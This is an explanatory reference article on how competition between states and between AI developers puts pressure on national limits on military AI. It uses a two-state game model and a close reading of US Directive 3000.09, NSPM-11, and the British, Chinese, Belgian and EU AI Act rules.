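# National limits on military AI under competitive pressure

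## What is a national limit on military AI, and how does a race put pressure on it?

A national limit on military AI is a rule that a state sets for its own armed forces, banning some use of artificial intelligence or allowing it only under stated conditions. Different rules cover weapons that choose their own targets, software that advises commanders, and the control of nuclear forces. Companies that develop AI models sometimes include similar rules in their terms of sale to armed forces. States and companies can adopt these limits without a treaty or any way to inspect what their rivals do. Critics think this makes the limits fragile, because a side that holds back may be at a disadvantage if its rivals do not do the same.

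In 2015, AI and robotics researchers published an open letter against autonomous weapons, in which they called a global arms race "virtually inevitable" if any major power pressed ahead with developing them. In 2020, Will Roper, then head of acquisition for the US Air Force, warned that the United States might fall behind in a "digital arms race with China". The defence analyst Paul Scharre quotes both warnings in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) and disputes the term "arms race".

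### The terms

The Pentagon's AI strategy of 2018 defined artificial intelligence broadly, as the ability of machines to do work that would ordinarily call for human intelligence, from spotting patterns to making predictions. Military AI is any use of such systems by armed forces, and much of it is far from a weapon. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), which sets out a $350 billion request on top of the Pentagon's regular budget, includes money for AI that helps with equipment maintenance and intelligence reports. (Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

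Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. For example, after a crew switches on a ship's missile defence, it can detect incoming missiles and fire at them faster than a person could approve each shot. A decision-support system proposes a target or a course of action and leaves the decision to a human. For instance, a program might sort through drone video, mark a vehicle as a probable missile launcher and pass the image to an officer, who decides what to do.

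A limit restricts what armed forces may do with AI, while a safeguard is a test, review, technical control or record that makes a permitted use safer. One example of a limit is the assurance several nations have given that they will not hand nuclear launch decisions to AI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Testing is a safeguard, and it can be cut short. Under schedule pressure, the programme for the V-22 Osprey, an American tiltrotor aircraft, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard called vortex ring state. In April 2000 that hazard caused a crash that killed 19 service members. A government can abolish a limit while keeping every safeguard, or keep a limit while cutting the testing of everything it allows.

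A limit is unilateral when the state or developer that adopts it has no matching obligation from its rivals. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, applies to American forces and places no duty on Chinese or Russian ones. Verification means collecting evidence that another party is keeping its limit, by inspection, monitoring or intelligence. Cold War inspectors, for example, could count missile launchers. AI offers them much less to count. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, observe that the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". (By their own account an AI model largely drafted that part of the article, but the point does not depend on who made it.)

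### Two races that feed each other

States compete with one another for military advantage and fear defeat or coercion if they fall behind. AI developers compete for customers and for the technical lead, often against firms in their own country, and those that fall behind lose revenue, staff and investors. The two competitions are connected, though each would put pressure on limits by itself.

A government can replace a supplier that refuses its terms. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told senators in May 2026 that Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had accepted the department's demand for "all lawful use" of their products, but that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had not. He was answering Senator Elissa Slotkin, who had pointed out, according to The Cipher Brief, that all the services were then using Anthropic's models. Replacing a supplier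 therefore takes time. Still, a developer's refusal keeps a capability from the military only until a comparable developer agrees to provide it, and each developer knows that its competitors understand this.

Competition between states also influences firms, because a developer can cite foreign rivals as a reason to agree. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wrote of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues quote the line as part of a narrative, now common in Washington, that the United States and China are in an AI race. Zuckerberg was discussing public policy rather than a military contract, but a firm could use the same reasoning to explain to its engineers why it had given up a restriction.

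Commerce can also strengthen the rival state. At the same hearing, Slotkin attacked the decision to let Nvidia sell China advanced chips that China lacks. Michael described a debate within the industry over whether selling chips two versions behind the best might keep Chinese buyers dependent on American technology and slow China's own chipmakers. He also complained that Chinese developers were "distilling" American models, copying them at a fraction of the cost, and then removing the guardrails. If he is right, a restriction that an American developer builds into its model does not survive in the copy, so it limits American forces more than Chinese ones.

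### The security dilemma

Political scientists studied the contest between states long before AI. John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950, and Robert Jervis gave it its usual definition in 1978: much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Charles Glaser later pointed out that this alone is not a reason for restraint, because making a rival less secure may deter it from attacking. But the rival's response can leave both sides with the same military balance at higher cost, or with a form of war that is worse for both. Glaser therefore holds that arming is sometimes rational even when the other side will arm in return, and sometimes a poor choice.

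Scharre finds two ways military AI could produce the bad outcome, and one is speed. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, asked in 2016 how the United States should respond if its competitors handed decisions to machines that were faster "even if they're bad". A state that expects this of its rival automates more of its own operations to keep up, and the rival does the same. Fighting may then become too fast for political leaders to stop or contain. Chinese writers have called the point where this happens a battlefield "singularity". On a smaller scale, trading in milliseconds has contributed to sudden crashes in financial markets. Market regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast, but states have no regulator above them that could impose a pause in fighting.

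A military that fears being second may also rush to field new systems, cutting its testing and deploying ones that fail. Armed forces want weapons they can trust, but they are also used to accidents. From 2006 to 2020, more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war, and accidents accounted for nearly 32 percent of all deaths in service. A slow bureaucracy does not prevent haste either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to its first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight, a decision that Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief of acquisition, called "acquisition malpractice".

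Scharre calls for better testing, openness about how that testing works, and talks with rivals. He says explicitly that recognising the risks does not oblige the United States to disarm alone. In this report's terms, he is arguing mainly for safeguards. Whether a state should also keep a limit that its rival lacks is a separate question, and the answer depends on whether keeping it would do more harm than dropping it.

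### A two-state model

The model that follows is this reference's own illustration. Its numbers measure nothing in the world; they serve to show which comparisons matter.

Two states each decide whether to keep or drop the same limit. Let g be what a state gains by being the only one without the limit, for instance because its weapons fire while the rival's wait for human approval. Let l be what a state loses by being the only one with the limit, and assume that falling behind hurts at least as much as getting ahead helps (l ≥ g). Let c be the harm a state does to itself by dropping the limit, for instance when a weapon fires on its own troops. Let r be the risk that each state dropping the limit creates for both states, for instance that a mistaken strike starts a war neither wanted.

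If both states keep the limit, each scores 0. If only one drops it, that state scores g − c − r, and the other scores −l − r because it suffers the disadvantage and shares the risk. If both drop it, their advantages cancel, but each suffers from its own errors and faces risk from two sources, so each scores −c − 2r.

If the rival keeps its limit, a state gets 0 by keeping its own and g − c − r by dropping it, so keeping is better when g < c + r. If the rival drops its limit, the state gets −l − r by keeping its own and −c − 2r by dropping it, so keeping is better when l < c + r. The risk that the rival creates cancels out of the second comparison because the state faces it either way. In both cases, c + r is the harm that the state brings on itself by dropping its limit.

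With g = 2 and l = 4, three pairs of values for c and r give three different situations. The scores are for one state, and the other state's scores are the mirror image.

| Kind of limit | c | r | Both keep | Drop alone | Keep alone | Both drop | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth keeping alone | 3 | 2 | 0 | −3 | −6 | −7 | Keep, whatever the rival does |
| Conditional | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −6 | −5 | Keep only if the rival keeps |
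| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −5 | −2.5 | Drop, whatever the rival does |

A limit worth keeping alone is one where c + r, here 5, exceeds even the loss from standing alone. An example might be a ban on a weapon so unreliable that it endangers its owner more than the enemy. When the rival drops its limit, the state that keeps its own still falls from 0 to −6, and its generals will reasonably demand a response. Within the model, though, dropping the limit too would be worse, at −7.

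For a conditional limit, c + r is 3, which is more than g and less than l. Two outcomes are stable: both states keep the limit, or both drop it and each get −5. Which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. If a state thinks its rival will keep the limit with probability p, then keeping it is worth −6(1 − p) on average and dropping it is worth −p − 5(1 − p). These are equal at p = ½, so a state should keep the limit if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to keep it too. Verification is useful because it can change p. Rumour can also change p, and if each side comes to believe that the other has probably given up the limit, both will drop it even though both would rather have kept it.

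In the prisoner's dilemma, c + r is only 1.5, and a state is better off dropping its limit, by 0.5 if the rival keeps its own and by 2.5 if it does not. Both states therefore drop their limits and end at −2.5, although both would have got 0 by keeping them. Each counts the risk it creates for itself but ignores the equal risk it creates for the other. Proof that the rival is keeping its limit helps only if the states face the same choice repeatedly and can respond to a breach soon enough to remove the gain from it. In a single round, a state with that proof would still be better off dropping its limit.

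Dodge and Hochberg argue against AI arms control. They hold that China favours international controls because it intends to cheat, and because it is behind in some areas and would profit if others slowed down, while American courts and institutions would hold the United States to its word. For the United States, they write, "Going as quickly as possible is the only plausible way" to stay ahead in turning AI into weapons. In the model, this amounts to setting p near zero and l high. If they are right about both, dropping the limit is the correct choice when the limit is conditional, as it is in a prisoner's dilemma. But the prospect of a rival cheating doesn't weaken the case for a limit worth keeping alone, because that case doesn't depend on what the rival does. To refute it, they would have to show that c + r is small, which is a claim about how the weapons perform and how wars escalate.

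The model also implies that as a technology makes fewer mistakes, a limit that a state should have kept even on its own becomes one that it should keep only if others do too. The first two rows of the table show this change, and they differ only in that c falls from 3 to 1. Good safeguards have the same effect because they also lower c. A government that adopted a limit because the weapons were unreliable should therefore expect its own engineers to weaken that justification as they improve the weapons.

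The model leaves out a lot. It has only two states and treats them as identical, although a state with fewer soldiers or slower communications may gain more from autonomy than its rival. The choice is all or nothing, while most real rules allow a use under conditions. Developers, allies, law and the view that a use is wrong whatever it gains are all absent. The model treats c as fixed, although haste raises the rate of errors. It also assumes that governments know the four quantities. Scharre stresses that accident rates for a new technology are unknown until people have tested and used it, and that organisations under pressure tend to misjudge their own risks, as accounts of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster of 1986 have argued. Officials act on their beliefs about g and l, which come partly from how they describe the competition.

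### Is it an arms race?

In 2021 Scharre tested the phrase "arms race" against a definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace had proposed in 1979. Under that definition, two or more states of roughly comparable strength increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, in response to each other rather than for domestic reasons. Military spending historically grew at a normal rate of 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race its growth exceeds 10 percent and may reach 20 or 25. The United States and China arguably met the conditions about rivalry and strength, but they did not meet the one about spending. One estimate put American defence research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget. Scharre added that AI is not itself a weapon and is more like electricity or the combustion engine than a missile.

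Five years on, the figure of 0.7 percent is out of date. In 2025 the Pentagon set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group to develop and field uncrewed systems in large numbers. The group's funding was $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026, and the Pentagon asked for up to $54.6 billion for fiscal year 2027, roughly 240 times as much, as DefenseScoop (2026) reported. The Pentagon also asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI computing infrastructure. It puts its whole request for "next generation technology and autonomy" at $102.5 billion, about 7 percent of the $1.45 trillion it wants in total. The comparison with 2020 is loose because the older figure covered only research, but the computing infrastructure alone would take more than 3 percent of the total request.

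The headline figure for autonomy includes a lot of spending on things other than autonomous weapons. The department's overview breaks down $53.6 billion of it, labelled "Drone Dominance". Of this, $14.4 billion is for defence against drones and $13.5 billion is for logistics under threat of attack, together slightly more than half. Another $16.9 billion is for buying unmanned systems, $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", and $4.3 billion for training and personnel. An unmanned system need not be an autonomous weapon, since a person may steer it remotely and choose its target.

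Congress has not agreed to pay either. The administration put nearly all of this money in a separate $350 billion package that it hoped to pass through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, called a new reconciliation bill with defence money in it "not an option", according to Smith (2026), in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*. The House committee's spending bill gives the group $1 billion (MeriTalk, *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*), and the Senate committee's figure is an additional $3 billion (MeriTalk, *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*). The reconciliation package had still not moved in November, according to UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for defense in 2027*, which relayed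 reporting by Breaking Defense.

American spending meets Wallace's threshold only if that package is counted. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the full request is 44 percent above the $1.01 trillion enacted for fiscal year 2026, far above what Wallace considered normal. Without the $350 billion, the remaining $1.1 trillion would be about 9 percent above the 2026 figure before inflation, just under the threshold. One exceptional year would be weak evidence of a spiral, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has described the autonomy money as a one-time investment that would take the forces from thousands of systems to millions, as ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* reported.

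The gap between the request and the bills is not evidence of restraint. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, objects to the method of funding and lists drone technology among the areas that need steady annual increases. It also notes that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it. Michael has said that if the package fails, the department would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to protect its purchases of cheap autonomous ones. This exposes a weakness in Wallace's test. A military that shifts money from fighter jets to autonomous systems can change how it fights very quickly while its total spending barely grows, and its rival will respond to the systems rather than the total.

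The organisational plans are consistent with the budget request. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single four-star headquarters for the services' scattered drone programmes, and created Project Agincourt to prepare it within a year. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November order that calls for a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and initial operations by 1 October 2027.

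As of early December the command did not exist, and accounts differed on how it could be created. Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorised by statute. The National Law Review holds that the president can establish it under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, and that only the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. The National Law Review's account seems stronger because it cites the legal provision and a precedent, the re-establishment of US Space Command in 2019. A Senate proposal would create a similar command with its own budget line and the authority to run operational tests. That authority bears on Scharre's worry about testing, because the organisation with the most to gain from fielding a system would also help judge whether it was ready.

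The consequences for existing limits are already visible. Hegseth has told officials to find regulations that slow the adoption of technology and that the department can change without Congress. Michael told the senators that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating" because of what an adversary might be able to do and what the United States had learned in Iran. Pentagon officials also point to drone warfare in Ukraine. So the pressure is competitive, as Wallace's definition requires, but China is only one of its sources. A permanent command would add a domestic source, since its officers' careers and budgets would depend on autonomous systems regardless of what China did.

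Evidence about China's spending is thin. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, and found that most of its suppliers of AI equipment were private technology companies founded after 2010. China does not publish a line-by-line defence budget as the United States does, so outsiders cannot check whether its spending on military AI has grown at anything like the rate the Pentagon proposes. Wallace's definition of an arms race requires growth on both sides at once, so no one has shown that the competition meets it. The term "security dilemma" fits what is known, since it requires only that each state's preparations alarm the other.

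Dodge and Hochberg infer from politics that Beijing is building military and technological power for aims opposed to America's, including a possible invasion of Taiwan, and that no agreement will change that. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and they urge the United States not to provoke such a race. These views are partly compatible, because a state could hold back from superintelligence and still build drones as fast as its factories allow. For limits on weapons, the drones are what matter. The two articles disagree about whether American acceleration deters China or gives it a reason to hurry. Scharre had the second effect in mind when he advised governments to stop talking of an "AI arms race", since the phrase encourages rivals to skip their own tests. Chinese planners do not have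 to infer American intentions from slogans, because they can read the Pentagon's budget request item by item, while American planners have to estimate what China is buying.

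## What limits have states set on their own militaries?

The United States publishes far more of its rules on military AI than China does. Its main rule is Directive 3000.09, an internal Pentagon order on autonomy in weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The first major update took effect in January 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original directive, examines the text of the update in *Noteworthy*.

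The update lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24. It added a set of ethical principles, a flowchart for working out which weapons need approval, and a working group to advise the officials who approve them. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that it imposed no major new limitations but turned a vague review into a procedure that people could follow. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the policy had not changed radically, and objected to this because it considered the directive an inadequate answer to the ethical and legal risks.

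### What the directive covers

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) applies throughout the department, from a weapon's design and testing to its use in combat. It covers lethal and non-lethal force and expressly includes guided munitions that can select their own targets. It excludes mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by laser or wire, unarmed vehicles and anything in cyberspace. Michael Horowitz, who then directed the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy, told DefenseScoop (2023) that he believed the cyber exclusion went back to 2012, and that other policies governed cyber systems.

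The directive also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, including much decision-support software. Targeting functions inside a weapon count as part of it, but a separate program that gives headquarters a list of targets generally does not, so it needs no approval under the directive. In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, for example, US forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets, according to Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, a South Korean article relaying Washington Post reporting. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating software that combines sensor data and picks targets as a weapon system in its own right.

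The directive requires developmental and operational tests of any AI inside a weapon, to confirm that it is robust, and leaves the detailed methods to guidance from the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* is therefore only partly right in claiming that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

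The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to a weapon's use of force, but its glossary does not define the phrase. The directive has an approval process for weapons that pick their own targets, so the standard can't mean that a person approves each attack. The judgment may come before launch, when a commander decides which weapon to send, where, for how long and against what.

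Most of the standard's specific requirements come from other provisions. Tests must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts and tries to fool it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or request new instructions. Operators need a display they can readily understand, a clear procedure for switching functions on and off, and training in what the system can and cannot do. Commanders who send a weapon over one valley for half an hour can therefore meet the standard if they understand how it will behave there, even if nobody is watching when it fires.

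The directive also allows for some mistakes. It requires the services to minimise failures, but its glossary defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which need not be the lowest possible level. Most of these provisions are safeguards, so they make autonomous weapons both safer and easier to justify.

### One munition's path through review

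Suppose the Army wants a loitering munition, a drone that carries a warhead and circles until it finds a target. Its software would recognise one model of enemy tank, and the drone would dive on the first one it detected, with no human approving the strike.

A guided munition that selects targets falls under the directive. Officials must decide whether it is autonomous or semi-autonomous, because a purely semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the senior review. The classification depends on who picks the target. If an operator picks a particular formation of tanks and the munition only tracks them, times its attack and steers itself in, it is semi-autonomous. A munition that searches for any tank of a given model is autonomous, because a model is too broad a category to count as an operator's choice of target.

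The same hardware can count as a "fire and forget" weapon in one use and not in another. It can count if a scout has just located a column of tanks, the munition switches on its seeker only when it arrives there, and the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the intended tanks are in view. It can't count if the crew sends it to search a wide area. A version that can operate in both modes needs the review.

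The directive also exempts some autonomous weapons from senior review. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles. A similar exemption covers the defence of deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. Another covers weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, which might mean jamming a drone's electronics. None of these exemptions covers weapons that select people as targets, so an autonomous sentry gun that fired at intruders would need senior review even if it were guarding a base. The Army's munition is sent out to attack and qualifies for none of the exemptions, and it still would not qualify if its operator had an abort button.

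The Army would therefore need approval at two points. The first comes before formal development, which begins at "Milestone B" for a major programme and after the preliminary design review for a smaller one. Research and early design work can go ahead without it. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They would check that an operator can restrict the munition to a set area and time period, that its design and intended use take account of the risk to ambulances or tractors nearby, and that the Army has adequate plans for testing. Government lawyers must also have completed a preliminary review. Emil Michael was one of the three officials whose approval was required when he told senators that the directive needed updating.

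The second review comes before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the research chief. By then the Army must have gone beyond plans and tested the munition in realistic conditions, including against possible enemy countermeasures such as decoys, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended. It must also have trained its operators, set up monitoring for changes that could cause failures, and obtained a full legal review. The definition of fielding includes putting a prototype into operational use, so the Army could not avoid this review by sending a trial batch to a war.

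A new version of the munition needs both approvals again if the changes take it outside what the reviewers approved. This could happen if the Army added supply trucks to the target list or adapted the munition for use over cities. The test is whether algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ", but the directive does not specify how much difference is substantial. If a weapon's makers retrain its software every few weeks, whoever decides which updates are minor has a great deal of influence over whether it is reviewed again.

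If the reviewers refuse, the flowchart leads to a box that reads "Do not develop or field the system." This is a real limit, but it applies to one weapon at a time, and the directive bans no class of weapon. Reviewers could approve a munition that seeks out and attacks people, or a swarm that no one supervises in flight, if it passed their checks. The United States could therefore start developing lethal autonomous weapons without changing the directive. The Congressional Research Service notes that some senior American military leaders have said the country may be compelled to develop them if its competitors do.

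The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", at the request of any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman. A waiver removes the two approvals and the checks that go with them, although the general requirements for human judgment, testing and legal review still apply. The directive does not define urgent need and sets no expiry date for a waiver. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a provision listed in the AI legislation database AGORA, would write into federal law a duty to give notice of such waivers. This would make waivers harder to hide but would not prevent them.

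Every official in this chain works for the Pentagon, and only federal employees and serving military personnel may sit on the working group. Kathleen Hicks approved the 2023 text as deputy secretary, a post that also carries the power to waive the review. A few people whose main job is to equip the armed forces could therefore yield to competitive pressure without the approval of a court or Congress.

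### The change of direction in 2026

The Pentagon's AI strategy, a January 2026 memo, set the goal of becoming "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components", as quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The strategy left Directive 3000.09 in force. The Pentagon also has looser rules that rank below the directive, such as six tenets of responsible AI from 2021. Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out that the tenets are only a memo, without the rank of a department instruction. Her review found that some projects did not follow them closely.

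In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the procedures US forces use to decide what to fire at, without announcing the change. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV published Bloomberg's account as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions, but a new chapter on the future anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of war and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

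The chapter is a forecast and does not authorise any weapon, so the Army's munition would still need both approvals. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Even if that is how the department operates now, the directive requires less, so the department could change its practice without violating it.

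In May, Michael told the senators that the directive should be revised more often. Someone who favours strict limits could agree with part of this, because ten years separated the first version from the second, and the 2023 text says little about the kind of software that found targets in Iran. But each revision is also a chance to loosen the rule, and the people revising it will have that year's fears about China in mind.

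On 5 June President Trump granted Michael's request. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The new text must ensure "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and fit the memorandum's general policy, which requires agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, test AI rigorously and keep it controllable. The memorandum neither repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" nor orders the Pentagon to drop it. Respect for the chain of command would be a poor substitute, because a weapon that a general lawfully ordered into action would meet that standard even if it then hit a school.

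The memorandum justifies speed by claiming that rivals use autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". It offers no evidence for this, and even if the claim is true, it counts only against limits that depend on how rivals behave. The 2023 directive contains no clause about rivals, yet the officials now revising it are treating its limits as conditional without having shown that they are.

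The same memorandum replaces National Security Memorandum-25, the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security, along with its guidance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes this as revoking certain restrictions. The 2024 guidance listed prohibited uses, including removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons, though that list is not the only basis for American commitments on this point. The Trump memorandum prohibits agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unauthorised or unlawful surveillance, but none of these prohibitions restricts a weapon.

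The memorandum is also stricter about suppliers than the directive is about weapons. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, a rule that is connected with the Pentagon's demand that companies allow all lawful uses. An agency may grant an exception for up to a year, and its head must report the exception to the White House in writing within 30 days. The directive sets no such conditions on waivers for autonomous weapons.

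The 90 days ended on 3 September. In late September the Pentagon had still not made a new directive public, according to Segye Ilbo, and as of early December there was no public sign that it had issued one. It may have done so privately, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The 2023 version is therefore the latest public text, and outsiders cannot yet tell from the wording whether the Pentagon has loosened its limits.

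American and Russian diplomats reportedly cut safeguards from a draft UN text in Geneva in September, which The Washington Post saw as one sign of the direction of policy. The Post noted that the deleted passages resembled the existing American directive. The resemblance is only partial, because one passage would have required a person to review each target that AI selects before an attack, and the directive has never required that.

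The phrase about human judgment may be the least informative part of the new directive when it appears. The Pentagon could keep those words and still extend the exemptions until few drones needed senior approval. It could also let one official approve what now takes three. Some proposals would tighten the rule. CSIS's definition would bring targeting software under review, and Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues for updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Congress may also intervene, since the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel has approved its own rules.

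The planned Autonomous Warfare Command complicates the drafting of a revised directive. Under the 2023 text, the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies must submit new weapons for review, while combatant commanders must use them only as approved. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", so it might both acquire and use weapons, and the drafters would need to add it to the bodies that must submit weapons for review. The milestones for the command that Vincent reports include career fields for robotics and talks with Congress about purchasing powers, but not a revised directive. The project's leaders wrote that if Congress passes no legislation, the defence secretary can delegate the authorities he already has.

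### Britain, China and Belgium

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the policy Britain's Ministry of Defence published in June 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand. The Army's imagined munition could meet this requirement as well, since its crew would tell it where and for how long to search. In November 2024 the ministry issued Joint Service Publication 936, a rulebook that turns the policy's five ethical principles into instructions for defence staff and makes named senior officers responsible for applying them. The rulebook covers AI throughout defence, including decision-support software, which Directive 3000.09 does not cover.

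The British policy is vaguer than the American one about which weapons it restricts. A House of Lords committee urged the government in 2023 to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon, and the government declined. In 2026 the Financial Times reported that Britain might let AI choose targets in war, according to a one-line mention in 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*. If a person still approved each attack, this use of AI would be decision support, which the 2022 policy permits. If no person did, ministers could still argue that setting the weapon's limits in advance was enough human involvement. The government might therefore be able to change its practice substantially without revising the published policy.

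China has set out its position in papers submitted to UN talks on autonomous weapons. In 2018 it listed five characteristics of the weapons that concerned it: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout a task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn from their surroundings in ways that exceed what people expect. In 2022 it distinguished "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which have these features, from "acceptable" ones that remain under human control. It proposed banning the first kind and regulating the second.

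Under the usual reading, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics, and hardly any weapon would have them all. The Army's munition would be acceptable if its designers added a recall command. No competent military wants a weapon that it cannot stop and that teaches itself new behaviour, so in the two-state model a ban on such weapons would be worth keeping even if the other state did not adopt one. The ban would also leave China free to build almost anything it is likely to want.

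These papers, written for diplomats, describe what a treaty should forbid. They give no orders to the People's Liberation Army. China is not known to have published a counterpart to Directive 3000.09, and outsiders cannot tell whether its forces have strict internal rules or none. China's published rules therefore cannot confirm or refute the claim by some American officials that rivals care little about human oversight.

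In July 2018 Belgium's Chamber of Representatives adopted a resolution asking the government to ensure that Belgian forces never use "killer robots" and to work for an international ban. This comes closer to prohibiting a class of weapon than anything in the American or British rules. But the resolution is a request that creates no offence, and a government that ignored it would face only political consequences. Belgium also gives up less than the United States would, because it relies for its defence on NATO allies whose forces have made no such promise. Its example shows that a state can renounce these weapons without waiting for its rivals, but not that a great power could do so while giving up as little. Austria, which also favours strict rules, has put most of its effort into a treaty.

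### The military exclusion in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding law that bans some uses of AI outright and carries heavy fines, but Article 2(3) excludes AI systems to the extent that they are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as ministries. The main legal reason for it is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. A company that sells the same image-recognition system to an army and a railway must follow the Act only for the railway's version.

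Because of the exclusion, Europe's most detailed rules on AI put no limit on autonomous weapons or military targeting software. Any such limit has to come from each national government, which can change it when it thinks its rivals are pulling ahead. Other laws, including the laws of war, still bind European forces.

| Limit | Legal form | What it forbids | Who can waive or change it | Does it depend on rivals? |
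|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Internal Pentagon directive | Developing or fielding a non-exempt autonomous weapon without senior approval | The deputy secretary can waive the review; the Pentagon can rewrite the text | Not in its text, though officials cite rivals as a reason to revise it |
| US memorandum NSPM-11 (2026) | Presidential memorandum | AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance; no weapons | The president | No for these bans; it cites rivals as a reason for faster adoption |
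| British policy (2022) | Ministry policy, with internal rules since 2024 | Weapons that select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement | Ministers | No |
| Chinese position (2018 and 2022) | Papers for UN talks | Nothing yet; it proposes a ban on weapons with all five characteristics | The Chinese government | Yes, since it proposes a rule for all states |
| Belgian resolution (2018) | Non-binding parliamentary resolution | Use of "killer robots" by Belgian forces | The government can depart from it | No |
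| EU AI Act (2024) | Binding EU law | Nothing where the use is exclusively military | No waiver needed | No |

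## Do those limits change what militaries build and do?

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Directive 3000.09 has ever stopped a weapon, because the Pentagon publishes no list of what its senior reviewers have approved, refused or waived. Better evidence exists on the Pentagon's looser rules, the six tenets of responsible AI from 2021, whose application the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed in a report published on 14 October 2026. The tenets are safeguards, but the Pentagon also presents responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption. If it struggles to carry out rules meant to help it move faster, it may find it even harder to keep rules that slow it down.

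### Ten projects out of 378

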